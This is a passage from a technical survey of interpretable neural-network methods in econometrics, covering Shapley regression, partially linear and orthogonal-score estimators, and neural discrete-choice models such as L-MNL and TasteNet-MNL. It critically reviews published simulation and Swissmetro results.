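on that other part. If the network has learned an input's contribution correctly, βₖ is close to 1. If the contribution is noise, βₖ is close to 0. A coefficient above 1 means that the network understates the contribution, and one between 0 and 1 means that it overstates it. The null hypothesis is βₖ ≤ 0, because the Shapley values already contain the direction of the effect.

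The coefficient therefore shows neither the direction nor the size of an effect. To report these, Joseph adds a "Shapley share", which is the input's average share of the absolute Shapley values, with the sign that the input's coefficient would have in a linear regression.

The p-values are valid only if the network converges fast enough relative to the size of the second sample. If its error shrinks with the fourth root of the training sample, the regression can use only 100 observations for 10,000 in training. Joseph's remedy is to rotate the training and regression roles across many parts of the data and take the median of the results. A nominal 5% test must then be treated as a 10% test.

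Buckmann and Joseph (2023), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, used the method to forecast changes in US unemployment one year ahead. Their 2022 working paper of the same title gives the details. Between 1990 and 2019, a neural network had an average absolute error of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.64 for a penalised linear regression. The best model, with an error of 0.56, was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The Shapley regression they published is for that model, but the method works in the same way for a network. These are six of its ten inputs:

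| Input | Coefficient | p-value | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.13 | < 0.001 | −0.217 |
| S&P 500 share index | 0.94 | < 0.001 | −0.191 |
| Past change in unemployment | 1.44 | < 0.001 | +0.175 |
| Business loans | 3.09 | < 0.001 | −0.066 |
| Oil price | 0.30 | 0.387 | −0.035 |
| Money supply | −8.47 | 1.000 | −0.016 |

Industrial production and share prices have coefficients close to the ideal of 1. The model underweights business loans, whose contributions should be about three times as large. The money supply has a p-value of 1.000 only because the test is one-sided. Its coefficient is so far below zero that a two-sided test would reject the null hypothesis, which means the money supply's contributions pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction.

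The signs of the shares can mislead because a linear regression gives each input a single sign, even when its effect is U-shaped. Business loans have a negative share, yet Buckmann and Joseph found that both very low and very high loan growth raise the unemployment forecast.

Economists have begun to use the method elsewhere, for example in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), a study of inflation.

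### What an attribution describes

The main objection is that an attribution describes the fitted model and not the economy. Suppose two inputs are nearly identical, such as two measures of industrial output. The functions 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then predict equally well. Shapley values give all the credit to x₁ in the first, all to x₂ in the second, and half to each in the third. A Shapley regression would find a highly significant coefficient for whichever input the network happened to use. Its p-value shows that the network's use of an input helps to predict the outcome, but another network might predict just as well without that input.

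This is a practical problem because networks vary from one training run to the next. When Buckmann and Joseph repeated their forecasts with ten different random seeds, the neural network's highest and lowest predictions for a given month differed by 0.27 percentage points on average, nearly half of its average error.

Shapley values are also harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Averaging over a background sample treats the inputs as independent, so it can combine a sharp rise in industrial production with a sharp fall in consumption. The training data contain hardly any such combinations, but the network's predictions for them still affect the Shapley values.

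Some newer methods measure more directly how inputs relate to the outcome. In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2024) divide the forecast loss, rather than the forecast, among the predictors, so an input that moves the predictions a lot without improving them gets no credit. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops statistical inference for powers of Shapley values. Earlier methods covered the Shapley value at a single point, or other measures such as an input's contribution to R².

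None of these methods makes an attribution causal. Buckmann and Joseph make the same point about the relationships their models learned, and suggest investigating them further with structural models.

### A check on the Heston model

With economic data, nobody knows the right attribution. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested several attribution methods on data from the Heston model, a standard option-pricing model in which the volatility of the underlying asset varies randomly. The model's properties are well understood, so an expert can say which options should be informative about which parameter.

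The networks had to infer the Heston model's parameters from the volatilities implied by option prices. *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, KeAi, describes the input as an 8 × 11 grid of these volatilities. The Heston model generated all the data.

Brigo and colleagues compared Shapley values with LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP, three methods that explain a single prediction with a simple approximation around it. The explanations from these three methods were often unstable or made little financial sense. Shapley values showed which maturities and strike prices matter in the Heston model. They also helped to choose between a fully connected network and a convolutional one, the type common in image recognition. The fully connected network was more accurate, and its Shapley values made more sense.

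This is good evidence that Shapley values can recover what a network has learned when the network has learned the right thing. However, the study checks the attributions against financial intuition rather than a numerical answer, so it cannot measure the size of their errors. The simulated data also follow one known model exactly, which an economist working with 30 years of monthly unemployment figures cannot assume of real data.

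## Keeping fixed coefficients beside a network

An analyst who needs a coefficient can build one into the model next to a network. The simplest such design is the partially linear model:

y = x′β + g(z) + error

Here β contains ordinary coefficients and g is a network. If x is class size and z contains other characteristics of a school district, β is in points per additional student per teacher, as in a regression, and the network estimates how the other characteristics relate to the outcome. Econometricians call g a nuisance function because they have to estimate it but are not interested in it. The design is partially interpretable because β has an economic meaning and the weights inside g do not.

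### One slope, many splits

The design breaks down if x is also an input to the network. For any number c,

βx + g(x) = (β − c)x + [g(x) + cx]

A network can easily produce the extra term cx. If the truth is y = 2x, the data fit equally well with β = 2 and a network that outputs zero, with β = 0.9 and a network that outputs 1.1x, or with β = −5 and a network that outputs 7x. More data will not help choose between them.

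Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021), in *deepregression*, fitted a linear term and a network together to 1,000 simulated observations of y = 2x plus noise. With x in both parts, the estimate of β was 0.907, whereas least squares without a network gave 2.010. In larger simulations by Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, the typical error in the coefficients was mostly above 1.5, about as large as the coefficients themselves. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the network absorbed almost the whole linear part.

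The obvious remedy is to keep x out of the network. This assumes that x has a linear effect that does not depend on z. It also requires that z does not determine x, because a network that can reconstruct x from z can absorb the effect of x as if x were an input.

### Projecting the linear part out of the network

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, allow x in both the linear part and the network. They remove from the network's last hidden layer everything a linear function of x could reproduce, so only β can represent a linear effect of x. In the example with a slope of 2, this projection gives an estimate of 2.002 for β.

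Projecting during training has a practical drawback. Training usually proceeds in small batches of observations. If a batch has fewer observations than β has coefficients, a linear function can reproduce anything in it, and the projection wipes out the network. Rügamer therefore projects only once, after training. The analyst regresses the network's fitted output ĝ on x, adds the resulting slope to β̂ and subtracts the fitted line from the network:

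β̃ = β̂ + (X′X)⁻¹X′ĝ

X is the matrix of the observations on x, including a constant. The predictions do not change. On the Airfoil benchmark dataset, the mean squared error was between 6 and 14 with projection after training and between 113 and 115 with projection during training. An additive model without a network had an error of 119.

If training minimises the squared error with respect to β, the projected coefficient β̃ equals the coefficient from an ordinary regression of y on x alone. The residuals are then uncorrelated with x, so X′(y − Xβ̂ − ĝ) = 0, and substituting this into the formula for β̃ gives β̃ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y. The network therefore improves the predictions without changing the projected coefficient.

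This matters when the network is meant to control for other variables. Suppose an analyst of the California data puts class size in the linear part and gives the network class size, the share of English learners and the share with subsidised lunches. After projection, the class-size coefficient is −2.28, the same misleading figure as in the regression without controls. To get −1.00, the analyst would have to put both shares in the linear part too. Projection solves the identification problem by attributing to x everything it shares with the other inputs, which is seldom what an econometrician wants.

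The coefficient also depends on the sample if the true effect is curved. For y = x², it is 1 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3 if x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. *findr* (2026) applies the same kind of projection to a logit for credit risk, where the exact equality with a network-free model does not hold.

Penalties can favour one split over another without a separate projection. If the analyst penalises the network's squared output but not β, the best split makes that output uncorrelated with x, so β is again the least-squares coefficient. Other penalties give different splits. *LiD-GLM* (2026) limits how steeply the network's output can change and starts β at the estimates from a model without a network. This makes it harder for linear effects to move into the network, but full identification still requires a projection afterwards.

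### A coefficient that is the marginal effect at the mean

Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep a coefficient for every input and let a network adjust it:

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼβⱼ[1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)],  gⱼ(0) = 0

The vector x₋ⱼ contains all the inputs except xⱼ. Xu and colleagues standardise the inputs, so each has an average of zero. When every input is at its average, the corrections gⱼ are zero and the derivative with respect to xⱼ equals βⱼ. Each coefficient is therefore the marginal effect at the mean, per standard deviation of its input. This effect is a property of the fitted function, so it does not depend on how the network splits an interaction across two corrections.

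One of their test functions is

y = 3x₁[1 + tanh(10x₂)] − 3x₂[1 + sin(−2x₁)] + 0·x₃ + noise

Xu and colleagues recovered the coefficients 3, −3 and 0 from 200 training observations. But the marginal effect of x₁ is 3 only at the mean, and a table of NIMO's coefficients would not show how it varies elsewhere. With x₁ at its average, the effect is 7.8 when x₂ is 0.3 standard deviations above average and −1.8 when x₂ is 0.3 standard deviations below.

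NIMO cannot represent curvature in an input's own effect, because the correction for xⱼ does not depend on xⱼ. It did poorly on y = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² plus noise until Xu and colleagues added the squares as inputs. NIMO also has difficulty with a pure interaction such as y = x₁x₂. Both marginal effects at the mean are zero, but setting the coefficients to zero would remove the corrections needed to produce the interaction.

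### A logit with a network in the utility

The best-known model with separate inputs is L-MNL, the "learning multinomial logit" of Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*. It splits the utility of option i for traveller n into two parts:

Vᵢₙ = fᵢ(xₙ; β) + rᵢ(qₙ; w)

The function f is the usual linear utility with coefficients β, and r is a network with weights w and one output per option. For each option, the sum of f and r enters the logit formula, and training estimates β and w together. No variable in x may also be in q. Since travel time is in x, the derivative of r with respect to it is zero, and the marginal utility of time is just its coefficient.

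Sifringer and colleagues tested whether the model recovers known coefficients. In their simulations, people chose between two options with the utility

V = −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc

where p can be thought of as a price. They assumed that the modeller does not know about the interaction qc. L-MNL had p, a and b in the linear part, and q and c in a network with 25 hidden units. These are the average errors over 100 samples of 1,000 people, along with how often a 5% test accepted the true values of the coefficients on p and a:

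| Model | Error in coefficient on p | Error in coefficient on a | Error in their ratio | True values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true utility | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 97.5% |
| Logit without the interaction | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | 34% |
| L-MNL | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% | 95% |
| Logit plus network, all inputs in both | 60% | 74% | 460% | 25.5% |

L-MNL did almost as well as a logit with the correct formula. Its advantage over the misspecified logit is much smaller for the ratio than for the coefficients. The missing interaction acts like extra noise, which shrinks all the coefficients by a similar proportion. Most of that shrinkage cancels in a ratio such as a value of time. In the last row, where all inputs are in both parts, even the ratio is meaningless.

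Strong correlation between the two groups of inputs has the same effect, but milder. Sifringer and colleagues replaced q with a variable correlated with p. L-MNL was practically as accurate as the true model up to a correlation of 0.4, and it still outperformed the misspecified logits up to 0.8. The coefficients were stable with 10 to 100 hidden units, but with many more, the network overfitted and the coefficients began to drift.

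These simulations suit L-MNL because the true utility splits exactly as the model assumes. A harder test combined the real characteristics of Swissmetro travellers with simulated choices and strongly nonlinear effects. The true coefficients on time and cost were −1 and −2. A logit with linear effects gave estimates of −0.65 and −1.63, while L-MNL gave −1.01 and −1.99.

### What the network changed in the Swissmetro data

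Sifringer and colleagues then used the real choices, with 7,234 observations for training and 1,802 for testing. The values of time in this table follow from their coefficients:

| Model | β_time | β_cost | Value of time, francs per hour | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, nine coefficients | −1.340 | −0.695 | 116 | −1,433 |
| Logit, all inputs | −1.326 | −1.062 | 75 | −1,322 |
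| Logit plus network, same inputs in both | −1.146 | −0.897 | 77 | −1,257 |
| L-MNL, nine coefficients | −1.563 | −1.378 | 68 | −1,181 |
| L-MNL, three coefficients | −1.769 | −1.671 | 64 | −1,108 |

The three coefficients in the last row are for time, cost and frequency of service. With the network added, the value of time falls from 116 to 64 francs an hour. Sifringer and colleagues report the ratio inverted, as β_cost/β_time, so it appears to rise from 0.52 to 0.94. Most of the fall, from 116 to 75, happens when an ordinary logit includes the extra variables. The network accounts for the remaining 11 francs.

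The improvement in the test likelihood probably looks larger than it is. Each traveller in this survey answered nine questions, but neither the number of training answers (7,234) nor the number of test answers (1,802) is a multiple of nine, so at least some travellers have answers in both sets. Income, gender, origin and destination don't change between a person's answers, so a flexible network can use them to pick out individuals and repeat their choices from the training data.

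Several other coefficients changed a lot in the nine-coefficient L-MNL. The constant for the car fell from 1.08 to 0.11, and the coefficient on holding an annual rail pass fell from 1.54 to 0.21 and was no longer significant. Sifringer and colleagues suggest that the original logit was biased, and they found no worrying correlations between the two groups of inputs. But the network has its own constant for each option, so the constants in the linear part are not identified. The network's inputs also include the type of ticket, which may indicate who has an annual pass. A correlation with the numerical code for ticket type could easily fail to show this relationship.

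The standard errors do not reveal such problems. In the model with the same inputs in both parts, β_time is not identified, yet its reported t-statistic is −23. This is probably because the calculation treats the network as fixed and measures only how precisely the data determine β given that network.

### Is the split arbitrary?

The modeller's freedom to choose the network's variables, which Han and colleagues criticize, makes little difference in the Swissmetro data, where the value of time is 68 francs with nine coefficients and 64 with three. The choice matters more in small samples. Sifringer and colleagues also fitted L-MNL to Optima, a Swiss travel survey with 1,376 usable answers. With a full set of interpretable variables in the linear part, 79.2% of the model's test predictions were correct, compared with 76.7% for a logit. When they left only time, cost and distance in the linear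 part, the network overfitted and the model predicted poorly.

Han and colleagues' other, more serious objection is that variables in the network cannot interact with those in the linear part. If income is in the network, it can make a traveller more likely to drive but not less sensitive to the cost of driving. The modeller can add an interaction to the linear part by hand, as Sifringer and colleagues did for cost and income in Optima, but the network was supposed to find such interactions. Han and colleagues' own model instead uses a network to produce the coefficients.

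Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021), in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*, address the complaint that only some variables get a coefficient. Their model turns each category of a variable, such as a traveller's occupation, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers with one for each travel option. A higher number means that the category is more strongly associated with choosing that option. These numbers enter the utility with ordinary coefficients, so every variable has a coefficient. An extended version adds L-MNL's network.

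An embedding replaces a long list of dummy variables, which is useful when a variable has many categories and the survey is small. However, doubling an embedding's values and halving its coefficient leaves the utility unchanged, so the coefficient is identifiable only if the model also fixes the embedding's scale. Without the added network, income still can't change a traveller's sensitivity to cost unless the modeller includes that interaction.

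### How a regularised network biases β

Even when the inputs are separate, errors in the network affect β. Suppose x is a single variable with mean zero. Given the fitted network ĝ, least squares sets

β̂ = Σᵢ xᵢ[yᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ)] / Σᵢ xᵢ²

Apart from noise, the error in the estimated coefficient on x is Σᵢ xᵢ[g(zᵢ) − ĝ(zᵢ)] / Σᵢ xᵢ². This is zero on average only if x is unrelated to the network's error. But the network's error depends on z, and analysts include z because it is related to x. Networks also make systematic errors, because regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, flattens the fitted function to keep it from fitting noise.

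For example, let x = z + v, where z and v are independent with variance 1. The true β is 1 and g(z) = z, but regularisation shrinks the fitted network to 0.9z. The missing 0.1z is correlated with x, so part of it is attributed to x and the estimate of β rises to 1.05. With 10,000 observations and an error variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.01, so the bias is five standard errors and a 95% confidence interval almost never contains the true value. A larger sample may make this worse, because a network's error usually shrinks more slowly than the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

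### Regressing residuals on residuals

The solution is to remove the influence of z from x as well as from y. Taking the average of both sides of the model for a given z gives

E(y|z) = βE(x|z) + g(z)

Subtracting this from the original equation eliminates g:

y − E(y|z) = β[x − E(x|z)] + error

The analyst trains one network to predict y from z and another to predict x from z. Regressing the residuals of y on the residuals of x then gives β̂:

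β̂ = Σᵢ v̂ᵢûᵢ / Σᵢ v̂ᵢ²

where ûᵢ is the residual of y and v̂ᵢ is the residual of x. In the example, E(y|z) is 2z and E(x|z) is z. If regularisation shrinks both networks by 10%, to 1.8z and 0.9z, the estimate is 1.02/1.01, or about 1.01. The bias has fallen from 0.05 to 0.01. If the networks shrink by only 5%, the bias falls to 0.0025, a quarter as much, whereas the bias of the earlier estimator only halves.

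To see why, write the estimator as the solution of an equation:

E{[y − ℓ(z) − β(x − m(z))] × [x − m(z)]} = 0

Here ℓ(z) stands for E(y|z) and m(z) for E(x|z). Suppose the networks miss these functions by a(z) and b(z). At the true β, the left-hand side then equals E[b(a − βb)] instead of zero. Terms in which a or b appears alone drop out because x − m(z) and the error in y both average zero for any given z. Only products of two network errors remain, and these are very small when the errors are small. An estimating equation with this property is called an orthogonal score, and this is the simplest one.

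The networks must still be reasonably accurate. If both errors shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, their product shrinks faster than the standard error, and the usual confidence interval is valid in large samples. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov et al., 2018) develops this approach for machine learning methods in general.

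They combine the score with cross-fitting. If a network predicts the same observations it was trained on, it has already fitted some of their noise. In the extreme case, it memorises every y and x, all the residuals are zero, and β̂ is 0/0. With cross-fitting, the analyst divides the sample into, say, five parts, trains both networks on four of them and calculates the residuals for the fifth. After each part has had its turn, one regression on all the residuals gives β̂. Its standard error is

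SE(β̂) = √(Σᵢ v̂ᵢ²êᵢ²) / Σᵢ v̂ᵢ²

where êᵢ = ûᵢ − β̂v̂ᵢ. The result depends slightly on how the sample happens to be divided, so it is sensible to repeat the procedure with several random divisions and report the median.

This estimator's standard errors also reveal the identification failure that L-MNL's did not show. If x is one of the inputs z or is determined by them, the second network can predict x almost perfectly. The residuals v̂ᵢ are then close to zero and the standard error becomes very large. The R² of the network that predicts x is worth reporting because it shows how much independent variation in x is left for estimating β.

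For the California data, the procedure would estimate the effect of class size while holding the other two variables fixed, without assuming that they act linearly. A causal interpretation still requires that the model omit no other relevant difference between districts. With only 420 districts, a network may adjust for the two variables no better than a linear model. The formula does not carry over directly to L-MNL, because β enters the choice probabilities nonlinearly and a logit needs a different orthogonal score.

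### Coverage in a 2025 simulation study

Do, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Partial-Linear Single-Index Models for Environmental Mixtures Analysis*, took a different approach to confidence intervals. In their model, the network's only input is a weighted sum of z:

y = x′β + g(δ′z) + error

Fixing the length of δ at one and making its first element positive identifies the weights in the sum. Do and colleagues trained β, δ and the network together without using an orthogonal score, then repeated the training on 100 bootstrap samples to get standard errors.

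They simulated 50 datasets for each of three shapes of g. The model had three fixed coefficients, of which the first was 1 and the others −0.5 and 0.5. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of datasets:

| Outcome | Observations | Bias in first coefficient | Coverage, first coefficient | Coverage, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 500 | −0.09 to −0.10 | 84–88% | 98–100% |
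| Continuous | 2,000 | about −0.01 | 94–96% | 94–98% |
| Yes or no | 500 | −0.32 to −0.35 | 58–60% | 88–96% |
| Yes or no | 2,000 | −0.04 to −0.08 | 90–98% | 96–100% |

With 2,000 observations and a continuous outcome, the intervals work well. Their coverage is slightly better than the 86–94% from an older version of the model, which uses splines instead of a network. But coverage was estimated from only 50 datasets, so an estimate of 95% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

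With 500 observations, the estimate of the first coefficient is too close to zero. Do and colleagues call the resulting coverage of 58% slightly low, which understates the problem. The bootstrap cannot correct this because training shrinks the estimate in every bootstrap sample too. For a continuous outcome and a linear g, the bootstrap standard error was 0.100, nearly twice the true spread of 0.053. The intervals were far too wide, but still missed the true value too often because they were centred too close to zero.

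The simulations are also easier than most economic applications. Do and colleagues seem to have drawn x independently of z, so errors in the network could not bias β in the way described above. The shrinkage probably came from regularisation or early stopping acting on the coefficients themselves. When x and z are related, errors in the network add a second bias to this shrinkage, even in samples where these intervals worked well.

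Their application had 800 adults, closer to the smaller simulated samples. It related the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, to eight environmental exposures, and gave age, sex and ethnicity fixed coefficients. The network model's coefficient for the "other race" category was 0.003, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.38, while the spline version had given 0.41, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.68. One cannot tell from the data which is right, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the network model again shrank its coefficients towards zero.

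## Using a network to produce coefficients that vary

L-MNL gives every traveller the same time and cost coefficients. A network can instead produce coefficients that vary with travellers' observed characteristics. Each output of the network is then a coefficient in an economic model, so it can be interpreted even though the network's weights cannot. Structural parameters that vary in this way are called parameter functions.

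### A logit with tastes from a network

TasteNet-MNL, the hybrid model of Han and colleagues, separates a traveller's characteristics z, such as income and age, from the attributes of each travel option, such as time and cost. The utility of option i for traveller n is

Vᵢₙ = βᵢ(zₙ; w)′xᵢₙ + αᵢ′f(x̃ᵢₙ, zₙ)

In the first term, a network with weights w computes the coefficients β from z, which multiply the attributes x. The second term is an ordinary utility with fixed coefficients α for the remaining attributes x̃. The modeller decides which coefficients, possibly all of them, come from the network. L-MNL is roughly the special case in which the network produces only the constants.

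Among travellers with the same z, the model is an ordinary logit. If times and costs vary enough among those travellers, the data identify the time and cost coefficients, and therefore the parameter function. The data do not identify w, but w does not need to be interpreted.

Nobody observes a traveller's true coefficients, so the network has no target values to match. Training maximises the likelihood of the observed choices over w and α together, usually with a penalty on w. For one traveller, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the coefficient on attribute k is Σᵢ (yᵢ − Pᵢ)xᵢₖ, where yᵢ is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Back-propagation multiplies this by the derivative of the coefficient with respect to each weight. If people with high incomes choose fast options more often than the model predicts, training adjusts the weights to make these people's time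 coefficient more negative.

Transforming the network's output can force a coefficient to take the right sign. If b is the raw output, both −max(0, −b) and −exp(−b) rule out positive values. The constraint holds for every possible traveller, whereas penalizing wrong signs during training does not guarantee the right sign for people outside the sample. The max transform sets the coefficient to exactly zero whenever b is positive, and small changes in the weights then have no effect on that traveller's coefficient. The exponential transform never reaches zero, but equal steps in b multiply the coefficient by equal factors, which can produce very large negative values for some people.

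### Recovering known values of time

Han and colleagues simulated 14,000 choices between two travel options. The cost coefficient was −1, and the time coefficient was

−0.1 − 0.5 inc − 0.1 full + 0.05 flex − 0.2 inc × full + 0.05 inc × flex + 0.1 full × flex

Here inc is income in dollars per minute, and full and flex are dummies for full-time work and flexible hours. A full-time worker without flexible hours who earns $30 an hour has a time coefficient of −0.55, which corresponds to a value of time of $33 an hour.

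The study compared TasteNet-MNL with a logit that had the correct formula and with four logits that left out interactions. Two of those four allowed the time coefficient to vary randomly between people.

| Model | Average error in coefficients | Correct test predictions | Average error in values of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without interactions | 63% | 72.2% | 10.1% |
| Logit with one of the three interactions | 52% | 72.4% | 10.1% |
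| Random coefficient, no interactions | 64% | 72.4% | not reported |
| Random coefficient, one interaction | 61% | 72.3% | not reported |
| TasteNet-MNL | 15% | 78.6% | 0.3% |
| Logit with the correct formula | 11% | 78.5% | 0.5% |

TasteNet-MNL has no coefficient on inc × full, so to get the 15%, Han and colleagues regressed the network's predicted time coefficients on the characteristics and the correct list of interactions, which an analyst with real data would not know. The first column also exaggerates the gap, because each interaction missing from the misspecified logits counts as a 100% error. The values of time are a fairer comparison. For 200 new people with incomes spread evenly up to $60 an hour, the network's average error was 1.6%, compared with 10–14% for the two misspecified logits and 1.5% for the correct one.

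Both random coefficient models showed statistically significant random variation in the time coefficient, although the simulated data contain none. They attributed the effects of the missing interactions to unexplained differences between people.

With only three characteristics, though, an analyst could include every pairwise interaction in a logit, which would then be the correct model for the simulated data. The simulation shows that the network can find interactions without being given a list of them, but a harder test would involve many characteristics or nonlinear effects.

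### What the hidden units add

The network in this simulation has seven hidden ReLU units, and Han and colleagues published all its weights. Unit 6 is dead, with every weight equal to zero. This probably happened because the unit output zero for everyone in the training data. The likelihood then doesn't affect the unit's weights, and the penalty shrinks them to zero.

Han and colleagues labelled the other units by looking at which people switch them on. The weights make it possible to test those labels. Take someone who earns $30 an hour without flexible hours, and compare full-time work with part-time work. Each unit changes the time coefficient by this much:

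| Unit | Label | Change in time coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income × full-time | +0.068 |
| 2 | Income × not flexible | +0.014 |
| 3 | Full-time | −0.169 |
| 4 | Income, not flexible | +0.081 |
| 5 | Income, not flexible | +0.062 |
| 7 | Not full-time × not flexible | −0.259 |
| All units | | −0.203 |

The true change is −0.200, so the fitted function is very accurate. However, the units' labels are a poor guide to how the network produces this change. Unit 7 contributes more than the unit labelled "full-time", and four other units have contributions of the opposite sign that together are larger than the whole effect. Units 4 and 5 have nearly the same input weights, so the data barely determine how the effect of income is divided between them.

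Han and colleagues also got a sign wrong when they wrote that unit 3 gives full-time workers a lower value of time because its output weight is negative. A negative output weight makes the time coefficient more negative, which means a higher value of time, as they correctly said of units 4 and 5. They misread this weight even though they had designed the network and it had only seven units, so an outsider interpreting a network with 80 units should not expect to do better.

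One label, that of unit 1, fits well. For full-time workers, the unit adds −0.197 to the slope of the time coefficient with respect to income, close to the true interaction of −0.2, and for others it adds almost nothing. But for someone without flexible hours, the unit switches off at about $51 an hour, so the fitted interaction almost disappears above that income. This is useful to know, though a plot of the value of time against income would show the same kink without anyone having to read the weights.

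### Higher values of time on the Swissmetro

Han and colleagues then fitted the model to 10,692 choices from the Swissmetro survey. A network with 80 hidden units produced every coefficient except that on cost, which they fixed at −1. The time coefficient without its minus sign is then the value of time, so a cost derivative near zero cannot make it explode. These are the average values of time in francs per hour:

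| | Basic logit | Logit with all interactions of characteristics and attributes | TasteNet-MNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 80 | 111 | 140 |
| Swissmetro | 84 | 90 | 106 |
| Car | 61 | 81 | 101 |
| Correct test predictions | 66.0% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The network's averages are higher because its distributions have longer upper tails. Han and colleagues trust these values because the model predicts better. L-MNL also predicted better than a logit on data from this survey, yet its value of time fell to between 64 and 68 francs.

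The fixed cost coefficient probably explains part of the disagreement. A logit's coefficients tend to grow as the model explains more of the choices, and in L-MNL the cost coefficient grew more than the time coefficient. In TasteNet-MNL the cost coefficient cannot grow, so a better fit can increase the time coefficient alone, which raises the value of time. Fixing the cost coefficient did no harm in the simulation, because its true value was −1. With real data it would be safer to estimate the cost coefficient too, with a transform that keeps it negative, or to multiply the whole utility by an estimated scale.

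The predictive advantage is also less secure than it looks. Han and colleagues split the choices at random, so many travellers have answers in both the training and the test data, as with L-MNL. The network has roughly 2,000 weights for about 1,190 travellers, and the chosen version had no penalty, so it has ample capacity to identify individual travellers.

The choice of model hardly affects forecasts of total demand. The elasticity of the Swissmetro's total share with respect to its travel time is −0.44 in TasteNet-MNL and between −0.41 and −0.45 in the logits. But TasteNet-MNL's estimate of the value of time saved by train passengers is 75% higher than the basic logit's.

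### A separate regression for every observation

*An Interpretable Neural Network for Parameter Inference* (Pfitzinger, 2021) applies the same idea to linear regression. Its "parameter encoder" network gives each observation its own coefficients, and the prediction is ŷᵢ = xᵢ′β(xᵢ).

The regressors are now also the network's inputs, which destroys the identification that TasteNet-MNL had. With two regressors,

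β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ = (β₁ + cx₂)x₁ + (β₂ − cx₁)x₂

for any c, so infinitely many coefficient functions give the same predictions. Pfitzinger selects one by shrinking the coefficients of similar observations towards common values. For each coefficient, the network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Training draws 100 values from it, computes the squared prediction errors, and adds λ times the penalty

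log(σ̄/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ̄)²]/(2σ̄²) − 1/2

where μ̄ and σ̄ are averages of the network's own outputs over a neighbourhood of similar observations. (The published loss function prints this penalty with the opposite sign.) With one neighbourhood and a very large λ, the coefficients are constant and the model becomes an ordinary regression. Smaller values of λ or more neighbourhoods let them vary. Pfitzinger chose both settings by the prediction error on held-out data.

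The simulated data followed

y = [5 sin(x₁)]x₁ + 0·x₂ + τ(x₂)x₃ + error

where τ is 5 if x₂ is above 0.5, −5 if it is below −0.5, and 0 in between. With 1,000 observations, the estimated coefficients closely resembled the true ones. Pfitzinger also compared each variable's contribution, βₖxₖ, with the contributions from Shapley values, LIME, an additive model and an earlier self-explaining network. The parameter encoder had the smallest errors at every sample size, correlation and noise level, in 50 runs of each. It predicted about as well as an ordinary network, so the readable design cost almost no accuracy.

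The comparison is a little unfair to Shapley values. Pfitzinger's benchmark assigns all of τ(x₂)x₃ to x₃, whereas Shapley values by definition split the interaction between x₂ and x₃. They would differ from this benchmark even if the network and the calculation were perfect.

The coefficients are also easy to misread as marginal effects. At x₁ = 1, the true coefficient on x₁ is 4.2, but the derivative of 5x₁ sin(x₁) is 6.9. The coefficient on x₂ is zero everywhere, yet raising x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 changes y by 5x₃. Pfitzinger proved that the coefficient and the marginal effect are equal where the coefficients do not change with the inputs, but a network is used to model coefficients that do change. An analyst can get marginal effects by differentiating the whole prediction.

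σ is not a standard error either. Duplicating every observation would double both parts of the loss but leave σ unchanged, as long as λ and the neighbourhoods stayed the same. A standard error calculated from the doubled sample would fall by 29%. If the coefficients do not vary at all, the loss is lowest when σ is zero, however small the sample.

Pfitzinger's application to stock returns from 2000 to 2021 avoids the identification problem by separating the two groups of variables. The only regressor is the market's return above the risk-free rate. The network computes the constant and the slope, which investors call beta, from six economic indicators, such as interest rates and expected inflation. Its estimate of beta for financial stocks jumped in the 2008 crisis and was back at a moderate level by 2010. Regressions on the most recent two or five years kept the estimate high until the crisis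 dropped out of their window. Pfitzinger also used bands of two σ to judge whether the constant differs from zero, but σ cannot show this.

### Choices with consequences for later

The choice models so far treat each decision as if it had no effect on later ones. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, put a network into a model where it does. A store manager who orders detergent today has more stock to keep tomorrow. Let U hold the expected utility in each possible state under the observed ordering behaviour, F the probabilities of moving between states, and δ the discount factor. The long-run values V then satisfy

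V = U + δFV

If a network is part of U, every training step changes U, so standard estimators have to solve systems like this one repeatedly. Oğuz and Bray's estimator needs only a limited number of weighted sums a′V. Each sum equals b′U, where b = a + δF′b. The network does not appear in the equation for b, so they solve it once for each sum, before training starts. Solving these equations took 208 minutes in their application, and each training run then took 1.4 minutes on average.

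The data cover 38 detergents in 67 stores of a Shanghai retailer, with about 1.07 million daily observations. Networks produce the cost of holding stock, which may depend on the amount in stock, expected demand and the stock of other products. Oğuz and Bray add up squared network outputs from the lowest stock level to the current one, so the cost is zero for an empty shelf and never falls as stock rises, which is a stronger restriction than a sign alone.

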